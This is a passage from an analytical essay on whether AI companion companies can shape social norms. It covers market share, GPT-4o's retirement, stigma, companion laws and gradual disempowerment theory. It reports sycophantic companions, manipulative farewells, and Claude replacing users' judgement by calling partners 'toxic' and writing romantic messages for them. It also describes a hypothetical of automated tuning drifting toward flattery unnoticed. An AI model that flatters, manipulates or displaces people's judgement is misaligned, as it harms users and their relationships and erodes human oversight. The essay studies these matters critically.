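Suppose a company's companion makes its users less willing to hear a friend say that their manager had a point. The persistence premise requires this change to last, but rival companies might influence their own users in the opposite direction, users might rebel, other people might disapprove of companions altogether, and lawmakers might ban the behaviour that caused the change.

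### Rivals that cancel out and rivals that add up

Suppose a year with a flattering companion makes users 0.2 standard deviations less willing to hear criticism from friends, and a year with a frank one makes them 0.2 more willing. If a flattering company and a frank company each have half of the users, average willingness does not change. If the flattering company has 70 percent, the average falls by 0.08 standard deviations (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2). Norms can change even when the average does not, because norms belong to groups. If the flattering companion is popular at one school and the frank one at another, the two schools may develop different norms about criticism between friends.

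Now suppose that three companies, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the users, all sell flattery because it keeps people coming back. The average falls by 0.2. If the second company makes its companion neutral and loses a third of its users to the other two, it keeps 20 percent of all users, and the average falls by 0.16 instead, a difference of 0.04. The companies have a lot of influence together, but none of them has much leverage on its own.

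The real market looks more like the second case, because models from different companies mostly leaned the same way in the studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, 45 percent of people given a choice of chatbots did not pick the sycophantic one, so there may still be room for a franker rival.

A small company can also rent a larger company's model and add its own instructions, so several companion apps may run on the same model. If all three companies in the example rented the same model and its maker made it neutral, the average would return to where it started, and no company would lose users to a more flattering rival. The companies could add the flattery back through their own instructions, but the model's maker could still have more leverage than they do. Many apps don't say which model they use, so it is hard to tell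 how often they share one.

Companies that fear losing users may prefer to change together. In August 2026 Meta settled with the attorneys general of 48 states over alleged harms to minors and agreed to change the design of Facebook and Instagram. According to *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026), the settlement withholds about $5.3 billion from the states until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about as much. A similar deal between companion companies could reduce flattery across the market, but it would also end whatever cancelling out there had been between the companies' influences on norms.

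Companion companies have at least begun to discuss common principles. Hancock, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Companions* on a Stanford workshop that included people from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. A central theme was that companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. Participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should allow and when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

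### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The company had withdrawn the model's most sycophantic version that April, and some users had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style. After they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

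GPT-4o's return lasted six months. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) said subscribers had wanted the model back because they needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company wrote that this feedback had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, so OpenAI retired it on 13 February.

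TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time OpenAI did not give in. Some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. GPT-5.1 stayed in ChatGPT only until 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

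The figure of 0.1 percent probably understates how popular GPT-4o was with people who could choose it, because it seems to cover all users, and OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. That is still a small enough group that OpenAI could disappoint it without much harm to its business.

Users' protests delayed the change by half a year and, by OpenAI's account, made its later models warmer for everyone. The protesters wanted a warm and agreeable companion, the kind that critics expect to raise what people demand of their friends. Their protests made it harder for OpenAI to move users toward cooler manners, but no harder to move them toward warmer ones.

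The episode also shows that users depended on GPT-4o. They would have had less reason to plead for it if they could easily have replaced it, and they could not stop OpenAI from retiring it a second time. They were dependent but still had power, because their attachment to the model made them protest so hard.

The protesters were also reacting to an obvious change, because a named model had been replaced overnight. If a company made its companion slightly less patient every month, users might not protest, because no single change would stand out. User resistance is therefore a better check on sudden changes than on gradual ones, and norms seem more likely to change gradually.

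Settings that let users choose how warm an AI sounds also reduce a company's control, because not all users get the company's preferred tone. But users may choose more warmth than the company would have given them.

### Companion use as a dealbreaker

Existing norms also work against firms' leverage, because many people disapprove of having an AI partner. Match Group, which owns the dating apps Tinder and Hinge, surveyed about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39 in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*. Two in five said they would refuse to date someone who used an AI companion app, including 51 percent of women aged 18 to 24.

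Match Group sells introductions to human partners, so it benefits if people think AI partners are embarrassing. Its survey also asked what people would refuse, which may differ from what they do once they like someone. An earlier Match survey, from 2025, found that 40 percent of singles would count an AI partner as cheating, according to the radio station Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?* In the same survey, 16 percent had used AI as a romantic companion, which could mean only seeking emotional support that a partner would normally give.

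Axios (2026) reports Match Group's results alongside a report by the marketing agency VML, in which 49 percent of Gen Z respondents said they had a meaningful relationship with AI. Both results can be true, since a "meaningful relationship" may not be romantic, and people can disapprove of others for doing what they do themselves. No independent pollster appears to have asked whether using an AI companion is a dealbreaker.

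Stigma slows the spread of a norm by keeping users quiet. In Match Group's survey, 12 percent of 18-to-24-year-olds had tried a companion app in the past three months, so a woman with 20 friends of that age would have two or three who had. In the survey by Willoughby and colleagues, only 45 percent of regular users of a romantic AI said their partner knew all about it. If people are about as open with their friends, she would know of one. She would conclude that companions are rare, and each user among her friends would think they were nearly alone. None of them could make it common knowledge that people now expect more of each other.

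But stigma hides the companion better than the expectations users get from it. A user who is ashamed of her companion can still complain about a late reply, and her friends will hear the complaint without knowing where the expectation came from. If they knew, they might laugh and tell her that people are not chatbots. Secrecy could help a new expectation spread by hiding the easiest reason to dismiss it.

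Stigma may not deter the most attached users much. The people Lee and colleagues studied found changes to the AI more disruptive than public opinion. In Katie Couric Media's *The Real Problem With AI Companions*, the writer Bridget Todd also argues that contempt for people who use companions has drawn political attention away from the companies that design them.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI companions have multiplied since 2025, mostly in response to suicides and other harm to young people. Many of the rules require disclosure, such as telling users they are talking to a machine. The table lists the main laws, their status in early December 2026, and what they require beyond disclosure.

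| Law | Status | Requirements beyond disclosure | Main group protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force | Measures against suicide and self-harm content; limits on sexual content | All users for self-harm, minors for sexual content |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026 | Time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents | Minors |
| New York, 2025 companion law | In force | Safety measures similar to SB 243's | All users |
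| New York, S. 9051-B | Starts 1 January 2027 | No flattery, emotional appeals or claims of a relationship | Minors |
| China, measures on humanlike AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | No excessive catering to users, fostering of dependence or obstruction of goodbyes | All users, with extra rules for minors |
| European Union, AI Act | Relevant rules in force | No manipulation that causes significant harm | All users |

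California's first law on AI companions barely regulates how they behave as friends. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires every operator to have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version, described in a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, would also have limited strategies for maximising engagement and required independent audits. The legislature dropped both provisions, so the final law puts almost no limits on optimising companions for engagement.

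The state's second law goes further, requiring chatbot companies to limit how long minors can chat and to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says in LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires independent audits. OpenAI supported the law. A large company may not mind such rules if its rivals have to follow them too.

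New York has had a companion law since 5 November 2025, with reminders every three hours and safety provisions like those of SB 243. Its new law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bears much more directly on norms. It prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors, several of which are typical of companion apps. A chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with a minor, flatter her, make emotional appeals, or ask about her feelings beyond responding directly to what she wrote. It also may not use personal information that she gave it in an earlier session.

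From January, New York law prohibits a chatbot from calling itself a 16-year-old's friend or telling her how brilliant she is. If she tells it on Monday that her teacher criticised her, it can't ask on Tuesday how things went with the teacher. If read literally, the law might also stop it from saying that the teacher had a point, because it prohibits outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions. Gluck thinks the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear.

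The law could also affect adults. A company may offer the prohibited features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses an age check should get the plainer chatbot. The law's definition of a companion is broad enough to cover general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Other American states are following. Twelve had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, and the Oregon and Washington laws also take effect on 1 January, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) says companies might respond to the differences between these laws by adopting the strictest standard everywhere. A few states could then change how companions behave across the country.

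China has the broadest rules on conduct now in force. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent, damage their real relationships or design a service to replace real social interaction. When a user asks to leave, the companion must stop promptly and not keep the conversation going, which would rule out the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Minors may not have virtual partners or family members.

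The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation endangers someone's life or health. Officials can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a stronger penalty. Companies must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The measures probably don't apply to foreign providers.

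Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. So far, data protection law has affected companions more visibly. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Italy fined the owner of Replika €5 million, partly over age checks.

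The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has investigated companions more than it has regulated them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess the safety of their companion chatbots and make money from engagement. The inquiry does not require them to change their products. A legal analysis on Mondaq finds that the FTC appears to have largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over what their products can do. In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, not companions, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

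Without binding rules, a company's restraint may last only as long as its owner wants it to. When Character.AI went up for sale, state attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Whether any rule covers influence on norms

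None of these laws mentions what people expect of each other. They protect individual users from suicide, sexual content, dependence and deception. The Chinese measures come closest because they refer to users' real relationships, but they treat damage to those relationships as harm to the user. It would be hard to prosecute a company under any of these laws if its companion left users content and sociable but made them impatient with friends who are slow to reply. The European ban covers manipulation of groups as well as individuals, but it requires significant harm, and slightly worse manners would be unlikely to qualify.

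On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI developers that "steer" their models toward objectives users don't expect. Such developers would probably be committing false advertising unless they clearly disclosed those objectives. This is the American proposal that comes closest to the idea of leverage, though it is about accuracy. It might cover a company that secretly tuned its companion to change users' manners, but it less clearly covers one that tuned its companion for retention and changed users' manners by accident.

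Laws can limit firms' influence over social norms without mentioning it. If New York's ban on flattery works, it will remove much of the behaviour that could teach teenagers to expect constant agreement. Disclosure rules probably do less, since flattery and slanted writing assistants swayed people in experiments despite labels and warnings. Labels should matter more for personas in public feeds, but SB 243 doesn't cover people who only read a companion's posts. It requires a notice for people who interact with a companion, whenever a reasonable user would otherwise mistake it for a human.

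### Governments and the same lever

A government that can ban flattery has more leverage than the three companies in the earlier example. Its ban would apply to all of them at once, so the average would return to where it started and no company would lose users to a more flattering rival. The government could also use this power for other purposes, such as making every companion defer to officials.

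China's measures require companies to keep their companions from damaging friendships and from producing anything that violates "socialist core values", which their training data must also follow. The official aims include national security as well as users' rights, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The measures bar a Chinese companion from opposing official values on some political questions, whatever its user or owner thinks. They do not show that the government has used companions to change how people treat each other.

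American critics have a similar worry about the FTC's proposal. In Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that the proposal would let the agency control what chatbots say by treating editorial choices as deception. One example is Truthly, a chatbot that promises to tell users the truth and discloses its Catholic outlook. Fentonmiller thinks the FTC could still accuse it of false advertising for giving religious answers.

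Fentonmiller relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and the editorial choices of social media platforms as speech. If courts extend that protection to chatbot design, New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions could also be vulnerable. Such protection would prevent governments from using companions to promote their own values, but leave companies freer to decide how a companion talks to a teenager.

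## Company influence and the loss of human authorship over culture

Companies and governments compete to decide how AI companions behave, but people still run both. In the theory of gradual disempowerment, the greater danger is that culture stops depending on people, so that nobody decides how the companions behave.

### Why culture has mostly suited people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to the economy, the state and culture, in which it includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. It treats each custom or idea as a variant that competes with others to spread. Until now, every variant has needed people to practise it and pass it on. Useful variants, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, often spread because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ones can also spread, by exploiting people's weaknesses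 or forcing them to take part, but a variant that badly damages a community tends to disappear when that community fails. The paper describes this as an imperfect guardrail.

Suppose a group of friends came to expect an answer to every text within minutes, even at night. They would soon be exhausted, and would either relax the rule or stop being friends. An AI companion can answer at night for years, so exhaustion never corrects its behaviour. Exhaustion still limits what friends expect of each other, because a tired friend can refuse to answer, but that limit is lost if people replace their friends with companions.

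Earlier technologies, such as print and video, changed how culture spread, but people still had to create it, pass it on and choose what to keep. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace people in all these roles. It could also invent and test cultural variants faster than people can learn to resist the harmful ones.

They expect several pressures to drive AI adoption. The most relevant to companions is that AI can cheaply supply unlimited affection, patience and understanding, which few people can get from others. People also lack "cultural antibodies", the defences a society develops through bad experiences with something new, as it slowly did with spam and addictive social media. Finally, network effects mean that people who avoid AI miss more as more of culture passes through it.

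Network effects seem weak for private companions, since one person's companion gets no better when her neighbour has one too. Social resistance may already be forming, as many people say they would not date someone who used a companion app. But that stigma concerns having a companion, and it does little to protect users from what they learn from one.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, one of which is relative disempowerment, where human culture flourishes but becomes a small part of the whole. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but remain marginal within modern states. In this scenario, AI companions act as colleagues, advisers, partners and therapists. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this outcome is obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to steer their culture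 or resist harmful trends.

In absolute disempowerment, people no longer matter to the making of culture or benefit from it. AI could keep spreading an ideology that ruined its human followers, since the ideology would not depend on them to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on reasoning and historical comparisons, not measurements. If 4 to 8 percent of American adults have a synthetic peer in the full sense, companions alone have not caused even the relative form of this loss.

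### What authorship over culture means

People have authorship over their culture to the extent that their own conduct, choices and objections determine which norms spread and which die out, even if nobody plans the result. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI and changes in language, draws on Keller's account of language change as an "invisible hand" process, in which many people's deliberate choices add up to something none of them intended. On this account, speakers have authorship over their language, and AI-generated text becomes one more contribution that people and institutions can still take up or reject.

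The norm about how soon a friend should answer a text could come about in three ways:

- **Many people shape it.** Friends complain, apologise, get tired and make allowances until most of them expect roughly the same thing.
- **A few companies shape it.** Executives decide how quickly companions answer and what they say about slow friends, and users' expectations follow.
- **No one shapes it.** Software tries out different behaviour, keeps whatever brings users back, and nobody at the company considers the effect on friendships.

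Companies have leverage over social norms when a few of them shape those norms, because leverage requires someone to choose a direction. Gradual disempowerment is mainly about social norms developing without anyone directing them.

A user who opens a companion app shows only that she wants to talk to her companion, not what she thinks friends should expect of each other. The software's responses to her behavior are therefore weak grounds for saying that users shape the norm when the software runs unattended. Her friend may have to live with the new expectation but does not use the app, and so has no influence on the software. When many people shape a norm, those it burdens can push back.

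Software running without human oversight can change a culture without suppressing anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, describes a future in which values that support human welfare fade from view because they do poorly under optimisation. Patience with a slow friend, for example, could fade this way if no company measured it.

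### How a company can stop steering

A company with leverage over social norms can lose control of which way it pushes them by following its own metrics. Suppose it decides that its companion should disagree with users in 20 percent of the conversations where they seem to be in the wrong. It then lets software test a new version every week and release whichever version brings more users back. Each winning version disagrees 2 percent less often than the one before and adds 0.1 percent to the number of returning users.

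The first change lowers the rate of disagreement from 20 percent to 19.6 percent, which nobody would notice. After a year the rate is 7 percent, and after two years it is 2.4 percent. Executives could still order a return to 20 percent, but if that also reversed the gains in users, the company would lose about 5 percent of returning users by doing it after one year and 10 percent after two. The potential loss grows every week, and the executives may not know that the rate has fallen.

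The numbers are invented, but OpenAI did part of this in April 2025, when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o because users preferred it. OpenAI was still in control, since it began withdrawing that version within days, but it might have reacted more slowly to a gradual change.

A company might be unable to predict its effect on norms, even if it watched closely. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) proposes that as AI gets better at describing a culture, it gets worse at forecasting its future, because the same models now take part in the culture and change it. The paper compares this to the uncertainty principle in quantum physics. If this is right, a company could have enormous influence over norms without being able to choose the outcome.

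In experiments, large groups of unconnected people invented categories for unfamiliar things and ended up with surprisingly similar systems. Shared habits of thought seem to pull cultures in certain directions, which would limit both what companies can impose and how far unattended software can drift, as long as people are still the ones adopting the results.

### From human text to models and back

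*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) explains how human and machine influences on culture could reinforce each other. Models learn from text that people wrote, and they pick up habits from it, such as repeating a user's views back to her. People then rate the models' answers, which can push the models further toward pleasing them. The text that people write with AI and publish becomes training data for later models.

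The best precedent for an effect on norms comes from social media. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that algorithms that promote emotional and moral content can lead people to overestimate how much others value expressions of outrage. If so, the companies changed perceived norms while pursuing engagement, probably without any of them intending to.

Removing AI-generated text from training data would not fully break the loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that people's own behaviour may already have changed by the time a model learns from it. If a woman comes to expect instant replies because of her AI companion, and then complains online that a friend is slow to reply, her post carries the companion's influence into the next model even though she wrote it herself.

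Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that told a journalist it loved him, is a small example of the loop. Users shared their conversations with Sydney and newspapers wrote about them, so descriptions of it entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make other companies' models behave like Sydney. They also report that companies now usually adjust their products to prevent this, so people have been able to interrupt the loop once they noticed it.

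Brinkmann and colleagues consider two opposite outcomes. If a few models dominate, culture may become more uniform and the models' owners may gain leverage. If each model instead adapts to its user's views, people may lose their shared picture of the world, which the researchers call a "Tower of Babel" scenario. Norms would then be harder for anyone to steer, but also harder for people to maintain, because they would no longer know what to expect of each other. Brinkmann and colleagues say that measuring how much cultural change comes from algorithms, rather than from people, institutions or other technology, is an open problem.

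### Whether culture comes first

Kulveit and colleagues describe the economy, culture and the state as affecting one another. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a spiral that starts with culture. A distorted culture produces distorted politics, which produces poor economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. Companions contribute by replacing the people with whom users would otherwise form and test their values.

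Sahoo argues that the loss of culture is especially dangerous because it is "self-concealing". Workers notice when they lose their jobs, but people whose values have changed judge the change by their new values, so they may feel that nothing is wrong. For example, a user who has come to find frankness rude would not miss having frank friends.

This is a plausible reason to worry about gradual change, but the workshop paper's evidence for it is thin. Sahoo presents no new data and relies on the examples of Sydney and social media. Sydney spread partly because people found it alarming and talked about it, which does not fit well with a loss that people fail to notice. To show that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, Sahoo cites two works from 2014, which cannot be evidence for what happened later.

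The idea of self-concealment is also hard to test, because both silence and contentment could be taken as evidence for it. People have noticed some changes. Users complained about GPT-4o's flattery almost at once, and podcasters seem to have begun avoiding "delve" when it became a sign of AI writing. But those changes were easy to spot, and nobody knows how many subtler ones people have missed.

Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture that would trigger a regulatory review if it fell too far. One part of it measures human contact as a share of all social time:

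time with people / (time with people + time with AI)

Someone who spends three hours a day with people and half an hour with a companion scores 0.86, the same as someone who spends one hour with people and ten minutes with a companion, even though the second person has a third of the human contact. The formula also leaves out what users expect of their friends, so a regulator who relied on it could miss a change in norms.

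### Signs of lost judgement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides the largest body of data on how people hand over their judgement to AI. Anthropic researchers and colleagues used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

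Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about users' relationships and lifestyle, compared with below 1 percent of those about software development.

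These conversations about relationships are the most relevant to norms. In some, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and advised them how many hours to wait before replying. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me". Users who send these messages pass on Claude's manners to people who may not know that Claude wrote them.

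The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see only single conversations, not what users did later. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 percent. They found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgement, but a user whose values had shifted would be unlikely to report it. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risk increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether new models, different users or greater willingness to confide caused the increase.

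They also tested whether ordinary training would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the ones that a standard preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. Users, however, had given higher ratings to conversations with this kind of risk. Companies choose what to train on, and training directly on users' ratings may therefore cause more drift than using a broader standard.

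The researchers suggest a link to gradual disempowerment. They expect that before AI replaces people, people will compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams do better work but express values their human members do not really hold, culture could drift away from human values while people still appear to be producing it. They do not test this. They also say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much distortion of individual judgement, so low rates of distortion in their data would not rule it out.

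### Older influences and better manners

Influence over norms by a few institutions is not new. Churches, broadcasters and advertisers have long shaped norms, often deliberately, and some churches had far more power over people's lives than any companion company has. But a church needs priests to preach and parents to teach their children, and either may soften the message or refuse to pass it on, while a companion company can reach each user without such intermediaries. This contrast is strong for churches but weaker for broadcasters, who also reached millions of homes with a fairly small staff. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that print changed opinion over generations and partly in public, while AI may do so within months or years, through mostly private conversations.

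Another objection is that users co-write their companions, so they may seem to write the resulting norms too. This is a good answer to the claim that a company dictates everything a companion does, but users can shape a companion without choosing the norms that result. Millions of users could each ask for a companion that never objects, without any of them wanting a world in which friends never object. They also write within defaults and limits that the company can change.

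In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that limits it. People have often organised against technologies that threatened them, from the Luddites to the Hollywood writers who struck over AI. Jedlička also expects some people to rebel against companions that seem to restrict their freedom, while others become loyal to them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture against it. Resistance makes an uninterrupted slide into disempowerment less likely, as Jedlička argues, but it does not always favour human authorship, as when users protested in 2025 because they wanted OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back.

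AI could also improve norms. Jedlička notes that designers could make AI systems that discourage impulsive, harmful behaviour and encourage people to treat each other well. A companion that listened patiently and sometimes took an absent friend's side might make its users better friends. One reply is that people can lose authorship over a norm even as it improves, and that someone still has to decide which conduct counts as better, a decision that a later owner could change.

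People can, however, learn from a machine and still create something of their own. According to Brinkmann and colleagues, professional play in the board game Go barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves but also invented new ones that differed from both the program's moves and those of earlier players.

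*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. The machines' strategies could outlast them if people rarely found the strategies themselves but could easily learn them and pass them on. The experiment used problems with a measurable score, which friendship does not have, but it suggests a test for companions. If users kept a companion's good manners after they stopped using it, and could explain to a friend why those manners were worth having, the norm would depend on people again.
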